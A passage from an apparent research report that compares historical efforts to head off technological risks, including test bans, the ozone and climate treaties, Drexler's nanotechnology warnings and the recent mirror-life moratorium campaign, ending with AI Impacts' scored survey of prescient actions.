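The test ban worked best of the three, although it provided for no inspectors. Each government could detect the other's forbidden tests from outside its borders. In 1946 the Americans would have had to send people into Soviet mines and factories to be as sure of compliance, and under the Biological Weapons Convention even a visitor to the right building might have seen only what looked like a vaccine plant. A treaty's inspection terms therefore seem to matter less than how much the technology requires one country to reveal before another can trust it.

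But the agreements also differed in how much governments had to give up. In 1963 the superpowers could continue testing underground, and in 1972 the United States had already given up its biological weapons. Baruch and Gromyko were each asking the other side to give up the weapon it most wanted. Governments may simply sign treaties that require little of them, and three cases are too few to separate this explanation from the one about verification. The Soviet violation suggests that the size of the sacrifice is not the full explanation, because the Soviet Union gave up little by signing precisely because nobody could check what it did afterwards.

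Public fear was most useful when it concerned a harm that people could measure in their own children and a remedy that governments could carry out immediately. The fear was narrow, and it faded along with the fallout. Scientists had the most influence when governments needed answers only they could give, such as whether a distant station could detect a bomb. They were sometimes wrong, as in their hopes for denatured fuel and their first estimates of how easy it was to detect underground tests.

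The diplomats who negotiated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did look ahead in one respect. They banned germs and toxins for hostile use "whatever their origin or method of production". The ban therefore already covered the engineered pathogens that Soviet scientists later developed, even though Boyer did not describe the new way of joining DNA until 1973.

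## Ozone loss and climate change compared

The strontium in children's teeth came from bombs that a few governments chose to explode. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and carbon dioxide came from refrigerators, cars and power stations, so governments could reduce them only by changing what companies sold and what people bought. Scientists warned about both long before either did serious harm, and most experts eventually supported action on both. Governments have since ended almost all production of CFCs, but carbon dioxide emissions are about two-thirds higher than in 1990.

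### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, well above the weather, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Manufacturers liked CFCs because they did not burn, poison anyone or react with much else. For the same reason the gases survive for decades, long enough to drift up to the ozone. There they destroy it in three steps:

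1. Strong ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom away from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide.
3. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine is free to attack more ozone.

One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before something locks it into a harmless compound.

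Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, described this process in *Nature* in June 1974. They inferred it from laboratory chemistry and from evidence that CFCs were building up in the air. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, but the public could easily see why it would matter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, notes that scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer in 1971, estimating 7,000 extra cases a year for each one percent of ozone lost.

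### The ban on spray cans

Americans used nearly half of the world's CFCs, mostly in aerosol sprays. Soon after the warning, they cut their purchases of sprays by more than half, before any government ban. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that might reasonably be expected to damage the ozone layer, so the agency did not have to prove damage first. The EPA banned CFCs in non-essential sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. CFC sprays were easy to give up because other propellants were cheap and people could also use pumps and roll-on deodorants.

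The industry resisted regulation. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the chlorine theory was "purely speculative", and companies argued that waiting another year for more research would do no harm. In Europe, where the public took little interest, most governments settled for voluntary codes. Britain was among the countries most reluctant to act. Its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), had influence with the government, and CFC exports earned the country foreign currency.

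The American effort then stalled too. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foams or solvents, and these uses kept growing. Scientists also kept changing their estimates of eventual ozone loss. The National Academy of Sciences put it at about 7 percent in 1976, 16 percent in 1979 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. In 1982, members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols in the 1970s if they had known then what they had since learned. Someone evaluating the ban in 1984 might well have called it an overreaction.

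### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. No model had predicted this. An American satellite had also recorded the low readings, but the software had flagged them as probable errors.

Some of the chemistry behind the Antarctic ozone loss was new to scientists. NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, explains that a ring of winds traps very cold air over Antarctica, where thin clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles free chlorine from compounds that normally keep it harmless, and the chlorine destroys ozone rapidly when sunlight returns in spring. Molina and Rowland had correctly identified the chemicals responsible, but the damage came sooner than they expected and in a place they had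 not singled out.

It is less clear that the hole produced the treaty that followed. According to a history of British policy cited by Sunstein, the hole transformed the politics of the negotiations. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the delegates deliberately left it out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. Aircraft measurements that tied it firmly to chlorine came out only after the treaty was signed. Both accounts may be right, because officials and companies could worry about the hole without using it as an argument. In March 1985, two months before the British paper, governments had agreed on a convention that contained no cuts. In 1986, DuPont came out in favour of an international freeze.

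### Montreal and the later cuts

Delegates from more than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had first asked for a 95 percent cut and the European Community for a freeze, and they compromised on 50 percent. Governments then tightened the agreement several times.

| Agreement | Richer countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFCs by 1998 and freeze halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992 | May increase use for ten years, then halve it over the next ten |
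| London, 1990 | End CFCs by 2000 | End CFCs by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996 | Date unchanged |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later substitute, by 85 percent by 2036 | Cut them by 80 to 85 percent by the mid-2040s |

India and China had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90 percent of the CFCs. The treaty therefore gave poorer countries more time, and richer countries later set up a fund to pay for poorer countries' switch away from CFCs. Members also had to restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members, which gave non-members a reason to join.

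World CFC production fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to almost nothing by 2010. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of all ozone-depleting substances. Independent monitoring has helped to ensure that they comply. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell. Other countries could detect the violation from outside the country, as with nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The method is imperfect, since governments meeting in November 2026 still could not explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries report emitting.

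The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the old CFCs are still in the air. The last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations weather agency. NOAA says the next full report is due at the end of 2026. Space debris and leaks of chemicals used as industrial ingredients could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

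The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to unusual winds and reports that it would have been even larger if chlorine were still at its 2000 level. Chlorine levels are a better guide, and the amount of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole.

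We have to rely on models to estimate what would have happened without action. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. Production might not have grown that fast for so long, but even much slower growth would have done great damage. The evidence that a disaster was prevented is unusually strong, because scientists know how CFCs destroy ozone and have observed part of the harm.

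Countries might have made some of their CFC cuts without the treaty, since many cut earlier and further than it required. But the EPA's projections from the 1980s suggest that separate national decisions would not have been enough. Without controls, the world was projected to lose 15.7 percent of its ozone by 2050 and 50 percent by 2100. If the United States acted alone, the losses would be 10.4 percent and 49 percent, so American action would mostly have delayed the loss.

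### Warnings about carbon dioxide

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who was trying to explain the ice ages, calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by five or six degrees Celsius. He thought that it would take people many centuries to double the amount and that a warmer climate would be pleasant, so his paper was hardly a warning.

In a 1965 report on pollution, President Johnson's science advisers warned him that atmospheric carbon dioxide would rise about 25 percent by 2000, enough to cause marked changes in climate. The actual increase was about 15 percent. The only remedy they discussed was spreading reflective particles over the oceans, and they did not propose burning less fuel.

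In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences asked a group under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, to check the new computer models of climate. The group estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and added that the oceans might delay the warming by decades. The estimate has held up well. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gave the same central figure, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. It used evidence that Charney's group did not have, including records of ancient climates and a century of observed warming.

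Governments agreed in the 1992 climate convention to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but at American insistence they set no binding limits. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, richer countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level over the period 2008 to 2012, while developing countries had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set targets for richer countries but not for developing ones, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

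Every country that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied with its target, although Sunstein had expected most members of the European Union to miss theirs. Some countries bought credits from others to comply, and the collapse of Soviet industry had made the overall target easy. The protocol therefore came close to reaching its intermediate goal, but the problem it addressed grew worse. The world emitted about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990 and about 38 billion in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project.

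### What each treaty was worth to the United States

Sunstein attributes the difference to national self-interest. He compares the costs and benefits that American analysts expected from the two treaties, in billions of 1985 dollars for Montreal and 1990 dollars for Kyoto.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the United States | 21 | 325 |
| Benefit if all members comply | 3,575 | 12 |
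| Benefit if the United States acts alone | 1,373 | 0 |

The Montreal benefits are so large because the EPA expected more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls. On these figures, the United States should have cut CFCs even if no other country did. The Kyoto benefits are small because the protocol would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, according to the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

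The theory fits some facts that are otherwise hard to explain. The United States pressed for strict rules on ozone and resisted them on climate, while Britain did the opposite, so neither country was simply greener than the other. Ronald Reagan, a Republican president, signed the ozone treaty, and no senator of either party supported the Kyoto Protocol.

There is also direct evidence that the calculation mattered for ozone. Reagan's officials were divided until a study by his Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits far exceeded the costs. The evidence for Kyoto is weaker, because Nordhaus and Boyer published their figures in 2000, three years after the Senate vote. Sunstein has to assume that senators already had a rough sense of what those figures would show. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that one cannot meaningfully apply cost-benefit analysis to climate change.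 That may be a good reason for governments not to rely on it, but it doesn't refute Sunstein's claim, which is about what officials believed.

A more serious problem is that the low cost of the Montreal Protocol, which helped bring about the treaty, was itself partly a result of the prospect of a treaty. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market.

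### Rival explanations

Ozone had several other advantages, and they mostly came together.

Skin cancer was a familiar disease that Americans could imagine getting, and they could start avoiding spray cans immediately. The contrast with Europe suggests that fear of skin cancer mattered. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic had the same science in 1978, but the American public was alarmed and the European public was not. However, industry interests also favored action more in the United States than in Europe, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of fear.

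It also helped that few companies made CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, and a few dozen companies made nearly all of it. These companies could also make the substitutes. Once American producers expected regulation at home, they had a reason to want it everywhere, so that foreign competitors couldn't keep selling the cheaper product. Coal companies, by contrast, can't easily switch to making solar panels, and dealing with climate change affects virtually every kind of economic activity (The Foreign Service Journal, 2010).

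The order in which governments phased out CFCs supports the view that they acted because substitutes were cheap. They banned CFCs first in spray cans, where alternatives were already on sale, and much later in refrigerators. Public fear was the same for both uses, since a CFC molecule does the same damage whichever product it comes from.

The ozone hole was a visible shock, and climate change has had no single equivalent. Heatwaves and floods also happen without warming, and scientists can usually say only that warming made a particular one more likely or more severe. But the shock can't explain the American ban of 1978, which came before anyone had measured any ozone loss. It might explain why the international talks succeeded in 1987 after failing for years, although substitutes were also advancing at the time.

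HFCs offer a further test. Companies adopted them because they do not harm ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Hardly anyone outside the industry has heard of them, and they do not cause skin cancer. But they have few producers, and substitutes are available. Governments agreed at Kigali to phase them down, and the US Senate approved the agreement in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that world production peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The cuts should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

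So governments can act together on a climate risk without much public fear or a sudden shock, at least where the industry is small and can sell something else. Kigali is an imperfect test of this, because its negotiators inherited a trusted treaty that already had a fund and trade rules, and that fear of skin cancer had helped to build.

### Networks of experts

The political scientist Peter Haas credits what he calls an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who agree on what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what governments should do. Leaders turn to such experts when they face a technical problem they don't understand, and the experts gain influence by advising governments and taking posts inside them. In a 1992 article on the banning of CFCs, Haas traced such a network among atmospheric scientists and officials in the EPA, the State Department and the UN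 Environment Programme. He argued that American policy moved first because the network was strongest in Washington.

The theory explains where governments got their idea of the national interest, which Sunstein's table leaves out. Nobody could have put a value on the skin cancers without the chemists' research. In March 1988, a major scientific review found ozone declining well beyond Antarctica. Within days, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, although its commercial interests had hardly changed in that time.

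But climate change has a larger network, with a shared diagnosis and decades of access to governments. Haas later argued that governments supervise the IPCC too closely for it to work as an independent community. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that in October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time to agree even on when the next IPCC reports should appear. But governments may supervise the IPCC so closely because acting on its conclusions would be expensive, in which case the network's weakness is a result of the high costs and not a separate cause.

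### What two cases can settle

The comparison can rule out some simple explanations. Expert backing is not enough for success, because climate change has had it for more than thirty years. Feedback is not enough either, because scientists have measured carbon dioxide continuously since 1958, so governments have long had the kind of proxy that Grace recommends. The need for worldwide cooperation and the long life of the gases can't explain the difference, because both problems share them.

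The comparison between ozone loss and climate change can't show how much fear, concentrated production, cheap substitutes, national benefit or a visible shock each contributed, because all five were present for ozone and weak or absent for carbon dioxide. The evidence from HFCs and spray cans makes explanations based on fear alone less likely and supports those based on substitutes, but substitutes and concentrated production still occur together. Solar power, which has become about 90 percent cheaper since 2010, may help separate the two because it provides a cheap substitute in an industry with many producers.

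| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert backing | Divided on the size of the loss until the mid-1980s, then strong | Strong since the 1990s |
| Public fear | High in the United States from 1974, low in most of Europe | Widespread worry, with less effect on what people buy |
| Lead time | Decades expected, about ten years in practice | Several decades from the 1965 warning |
| Prediction | Right about the cause, wrong about the place and speed | Warming estimate accurate so far |
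| Intermediate goal | Reached and then exceeded | Treaties signed, but global emissions still rose |
| Harm | A hole formed, but most of the feared damage has not occurred | Under way |
| Counterfactual effect | Very large | Probably some reduction, of uncertain size |

Sinick looked briefly at both cases in MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* and doubted that climate change resembles AI risk, but thought the CFC case worth further study. The CFC case comes closer to successful early action than anything Szilárd or the Asilomar biologists attempted. In 1974 Molina and Rowland warned of damage they expected to build up over many decades, which would pass the fifteen-year test. They had much less time than they expected, because the ozone hole was already forming by about 1980. The early start still helped, because by 1985 there were scientists who knew the chemistry, a law that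 did not require proof of harm, and companies that were already looking for substitutes.

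## Molecular nanotechnology and mirror life compared

When Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs, factories were already making the gases in huge quantities, but other people have warned about things that nobody had made yet. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler described microscopic machines that might copy themselves until they had consumed the living world. In 2024 a group of biologists described a bacterium made of mirror-image molecules that might spread across the earth because its natural enemies could not attack it. Both scenarios involve something that multiplies with little to stop it. But most chemists dismissed Drexler's warning, whereas the warning about mirror bacteria came from leading scientists in the relevant field.

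### Drexler's assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed a machine called an assembler, which would build objects by putting molecules in place one at a time. He argued that living cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which makes proteins by joining amino acids in the order that genetic instructions specify. Drexler expected engineers to begin with proteins and move on to tougher materials, until an assembler could build almost anything, including another assembler.

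Self-copying would make assemblers cheap but also dangerous. Drexler imagined one that took a thousand seconds to copy itself. After ten hours there would be 68 billion of them, and within two days they would outweigh the earth if they had enough raw material. They would run out of material long before that, but machines that could use plants and soil might do immense damage first. People called this scenario "gray goo".

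Drexler did not ask for a halt to research, because he thought a country that stopped would leave the technology to less careful ones. He proposed sealed laboratories, assemblers with restricted abilities and, eventually, defensive machines. In 1986 he helped found the Foresight Institute in California to prepare for the technology. After a workshop in 1999, the institute drew up guidelines, which cited the NIH rules on recombinant DNA as a precedent. The guidelines said that self-copying machines must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Designers could make the machines depend on an artificial fuel, much as biologists had made bacteria depend on scarce nutrients. They could also encrypt the machines' instructions so that a faulty copy would not work, which would keep the machines from evolving.

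The NIH rules applied to scientists who had experiments waiting to be run and grants they could lose. Following Foresight's guidelines didn't require anyone to change what they were doing, because nobody was close to building an assembler.

### What the chemists rejected

In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could not work. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold both the atom it was placing and the atoms around it. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough of them. The atom being placed might also stick to the fingers.

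Drexler replied in a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. He argued that if assemblers resembled enzymes, they would have the same limits, and if they didn't, Drexler needed to explain what chemistry they would use. Drexler pointed to his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, which calculated how stiff machine parts might guide reactions without water.

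Drexler and Smalley disagreed about how far one can generalise from the ribosome, and neither had an experiment to settle it. Smalley gave good reasons to doubt one kind of design but did not show that every design must fail. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could do, and recommended experiments.

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had reviewed the question for the British government in July 2004. They found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-copying machines of this size were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. They advised regulators to focus on nanoparticles, extremely small particles that manufacturers were already putting into products such as sunscreen.

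Drexler had revised his view a month earlier. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming, self-copying machines, because a factory fixed to a desk could do the work and could not replicate out of control. They thought that someone would have to build a runaway machine deliberately, and that new weapons were a more pressing danger. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". Foresight's guidelines mainly addressed accidents, so, like the Asilomar rules, they did little about misuse.

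### Money and lurid stories

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. It received $464 million in its first year and has spent more than $40 billion since. Nearly all of this went to new materials, electronics and medicine, and very little to assemblers. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final law replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", a more conventional branch of chemistry. Safety research made up about 3 percent of the initiative's budget in the mid-2000s and dealt mostly with nanoparticles.

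Drexler later blamed researchers who distanced themselves from his version of nanotechnology to get funding. The timing makes this plausible. Three months after Clinton's announcement, the computer scientist Bill Joy called in *Wired* for people to give up research on self-copying technologies. In Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, a swarm of tiny machines hunts people. Officials asking Congress for money had good reason to avoid being associated with such fears. Smalley, who had lobbied for the initiative, ended the 2003 exchange by telling Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children".

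The lurid stories probably made the warning somewhat less credible, but Smalley's technical objections did not depend on them. Drexler's promises were also as extravagant as his fears. The fear did not spread far. Only 29 percent of adults in a survey for the British review had heard of nanotechnology.

The early work popularised the word "nanotechnology", which helped other scientists raise money for other things. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke counts nanotechnology as a failure and notes that the risk was not salient. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nanotechnology among technologies that people may have had strong reasons to pursue but did not, although the organisation has not investigated the case. If assemblers are possible, the chemists' rejection of the idea may have delayed them more than any guideline did, because it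 kept funding away.

### Why a mirror bacterium might spread

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) announced the danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a paper in *Science*. They explain that all known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. Much of biology depends on molecules fitting together, and a molecule of the wrong hand often fits poorly.

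In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite hand. They would still fit one another, so the bacterium could live and divide like an ordinary one. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution would have to reverse all the molecules at once. But chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and other scientists are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. People might one day combine these methods to make a mirror bacterium.

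Small numbers of bacteria regularly get through the skin and the gut lining, and the immune system normally destroys them. It relies heavily on recognising molecules by their shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that immune cells inspect, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

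Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would survive well. He expects them to be at "a gross competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Many nutrients are also left- or right-handed, so mirror bacteria would find less to eat. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the *Science* paper, answers in Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* that some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images. He accepts that mirror bacteria would grow slowly, but expects them to die even more slowly.

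Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond double every day and their enemies kill half of them every day, so their number stays the same. A mirror bacterium that doubled only once every ten days, but that nothing killed, would have about a billion descendants after three hundred days. Ellington's objection would still hold if ordinary bacteria ate the shared nutrients first. Nobody can safely settle this by releasing a mirror bacterium. Experiments with single mirror molecules are safe and can test parts of the argument, but a result for one protein may not hold for a whole organism.

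### How the researchers changed their minds

Chemists first raised this danger in 1992, after a laboratory made the first mirror-image protein. James Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025) quote their letter to *Science*, which said that people who synthesise life should consider the matter in detail "before getting started", but hardly anyone did. In February 2019 some 30 biologists and ethicists, but no immunologists, met to suggest bold projects for America's National Science Foundation (NSF), and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalls in Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that everybody thought the idea was cool. The NSF then awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, to design, build and "safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells, according to the Congressional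 Research Service (2025).

The second warning began outside the field. Since about 2016, the philanthropy now called Coefficient Giving had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, so he asked immunologists and ecologists, who found none either.

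By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror life would threaten all life. Kate Adamala, who had shared the NSF money, joined and changed her mind. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first assumed that the body could make antibodies against any shape. Then he considered that immune cells have to detect an invader before the body makes any antibodies. According to Ornes, the group also briefed American agencies, the United Nations and several governments before going public. Drexler, by contrast, published a popular book first and argued with the chemists afterwards.

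### What they asked for

The paper appeared in *Science* in December 2024 with a technical report of 299 pages. Its 38 authors included sixteen members of national academies and two Nobel laureates. Adamala and colleagues wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first. They judged that mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. They recommended several measures:

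- Nobody should create mirror bacteria, even weakened ones, unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe.
- Funders should refuse to support work with that goal.
- Governments and scientists should prevent the production of a complete set of mirror genes or proteins.
- Authorities should consider monitoring purchases of some mirror-image ingredients.

They wanted no new limits on mirror-image drugs and thought that most research on synthetic cells should continue.

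At Asilomar, scientists had matched the barriers to the estimated risk of each experiment. The mirror-life group rejected barriers altogether, because accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories and other people could remove any safeguard built into the organism. George Church, a member of the group, had shown that disabled *E. coli* can survive among wild bacteria. A barrier that made escapes rarer would only delay the harm, as in Grace's imagined laboratory.

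### The response in 2025 and 2026

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than twenty countries had endorsed an appeal for rules to prevent mirror life. The Sloan Foundation ruled out funding work that would lead to a mirror microbe. UNESCO recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board advised that international safeguards should be in place "well before mirror life becomes possible". *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism.

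The public barely reacted. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry and was shocked when none came. At a large synthetic biology fair in Paris in October 2025, most of the audience at a talk on mirror life had heard of it only briefly or not at all.

The official reviews have been more cautious than the original warning. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a two-day workshop in September 2025 that was not meant to produce a consensus. Several speakers said important evidence was missing. Nobody knows, for example, how quickly an immune system would respond to a mirror cell, or whether existing predators could eat one. One member of the planning committee thought it too early to decide on measures to reduce the risk.

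In November 2026 the research organisation RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026), which explains the science and estimates that the technology is ten to thirty years away, but does not propose rules. The same month, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield 2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror life.

These reviews are not fully independent of the people who raised the alarm. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested the National Academies workshop. Coefficient Giving partly funds this non-profit, and several of the *Science* authors advise it. Matthew Nicotra, one of the RAND guide's five authors, also co-wrote the *Science* paper. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes the dissenters' arguments more valuable.

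### Where to draw the line

Few scientists want to make a mirror bacterium, but they disagree about how much other research to give up to prevent one. They argue most about the mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins much as a natural ribosome makes ordinary ones. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has worked towards one for about a decade, because it could speed up the search for new drugs. He considers mirror organisms far beyond current science and opposes hasty bans. Adamala would stop at the ribosome, and Glass says that making one would shorten the estimate of ten to thirty years.

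Ellington partly agrees with them. He told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Yet the National Academies credit him with suggesting that a mirror ribosome might be a sensible red line. He mainly objects to acting so early. He worries that a debate 25 years in advance will block discoveries nobody can foresee, and asks whether people should have stopped the transistor because of what social media might do to the young. Alexander Titus, a member of an American commission on biotechnology, thinks the subject distracts from existing biological threats.

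Alta Charo, a legal scholar who spoke at the workshop, warned that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it is really a ban. She also recalled that early laws against human cloning were so badly worded that they covered ordinary laboratory work. A moratorium is also hard to enforce. UNESCO has no means of enforcing one, and grant conditions bind only the scientists who accept the grants. Governments can pass laws that also cover privately funded research, as some American states and cities did for recombinant DNA, but those laws apply only within their borders. Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, would rely on funders and journals, since scientists need both, but she added that this would stop only legitimate work.

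### What expert backing can explain

| | Molecular nanotechnology | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|
| Expert backing | Most chemists dismissed the warning | Leading scientists in the field wrote it |
| Public fear | Lurid stories, but few people knew the subject | Alarming headlines and little reaction |
| Lead time | Forty years so far, and still no assembler | Ten to thirty years expected |
| Prediction | Untested, and Drexler withdrew the accidental version | Untested |
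| Intermediate goal | Guidelines published, with nobody to follow them | Some funders refuse support, but there is no binding worldwide ban |
| Harm | None | None |
| Counterfactual effect | Probably little | Some researchers gave up a goal, with unknown effect on the danger |

Drexler's warning had all six of Berger's features of an unpromising effort, and mirror life has all but one, low concern among scientists. The pair is therefore an unusually close test of expert backing, and the warning with that backing got much further. Within about eighteen months, the mirror-life group had persuaded a major funder and two UN bodies, while Foresight had no comparable success after two decades. Berger now runs the philanthropy that helped start the mirror-life effort.

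But the experts may have backed the mirror-life warning because the argument for it was stronger than Drexler's. Ordinary bacteria show that a cell of this design can live, and the laws of chemistry are almost identical for its mirror image. Drexler's evidence from the ribosome was weaker, because he wanted machines to do things that no ribosome does. Expert backing may therefore be partly a sign that a warning is sound, as well as a cause of its success.

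How much people had to give up may also explain some of the difference. Mirror bacteria were a distant ambition for a few laboratories, and their other work could continue without them. Nixon likewise gave up biological weapons that his government did not value highly. Scientists agree least about the ribosome, where they would have to give up something they want. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, stood to gain billions of dollars, and a frightening story threatened that money.

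Experts can also be slow to take up a sound warning. Chemists published the 1992 letter in *Science*, but for decades nobody with the right mix of knowledge followed it up. Esvelt and his funder changed that by taking the question to immunologists and ecologists. The chemists who rejected Drexler's idea may have been right, but an expert who says that something is impossible should be able to say which step fails. Smalley did so for one kind of design, and his exchange with Drexler was useful partly because it showed how much each side still had to prove.

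The biologists kept their credibility by first asking other specialists to find mistakes, and by publishing their reasons at length. Fear does not explain the contrast with molecular nanotechnology well, because a bacterium that kills plants and animals across the world is as frightening as gray goo.

Mirror life can't yet count as a success, because nobody expected a mirror bacterium by now. If none exists in 2050, that could be because the rules worked or because the organism was too hard to make. Better evidence would come from a laboratory that had the skill and money to take the next step and chose not to. The mirror ribosome will probably be the first such test.

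## Studies that score many cases at once

Two cases can't show whether the warning about mirror life got further than Drexler's because experts backed it or because its argument was stronger. A larger set might include a sound warning that experts ignored, or a weak one that they backed. Several researchers have therefore looked briefly at many cases and rated them all on the same scale.

### Twenty leads at half an hour each

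AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) describes a search for more efforts like Szilárd's. Its main author, Rick Korzekwa, gathered twenty leads by searching the internet, asking colleagues and offering a bounty. He spent about thirty minutes on each. He scored all but one from 0 to 10 on Berger's six features plus severity, then took a weighted average of each lead's scores. He found too little information to score the remaining lead, a 2006 conference on codes that quantum computers could not break.

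| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Early action (lead time) | 20 |
| Little feedback | 10 |
| Complex prediction | 5 |
| Novelty | 3 |
| Low scientific concern | 2 |
| Narrow solution | 2 |
| Severity (global importance of the threat) | 2 |

The published list prints the first weight, for lead time, as 520 because a footnote number, 5, runs into it. AI Impacts' other figures confirm that the weight is 20. Lead time and feedback each lowered the average case's score by 1.35 points, but if all factors had been weighted equally, feedback would have lowered it about twice as much as lead time. Lead time's weight must therefore be twice feedback's weight of 10.

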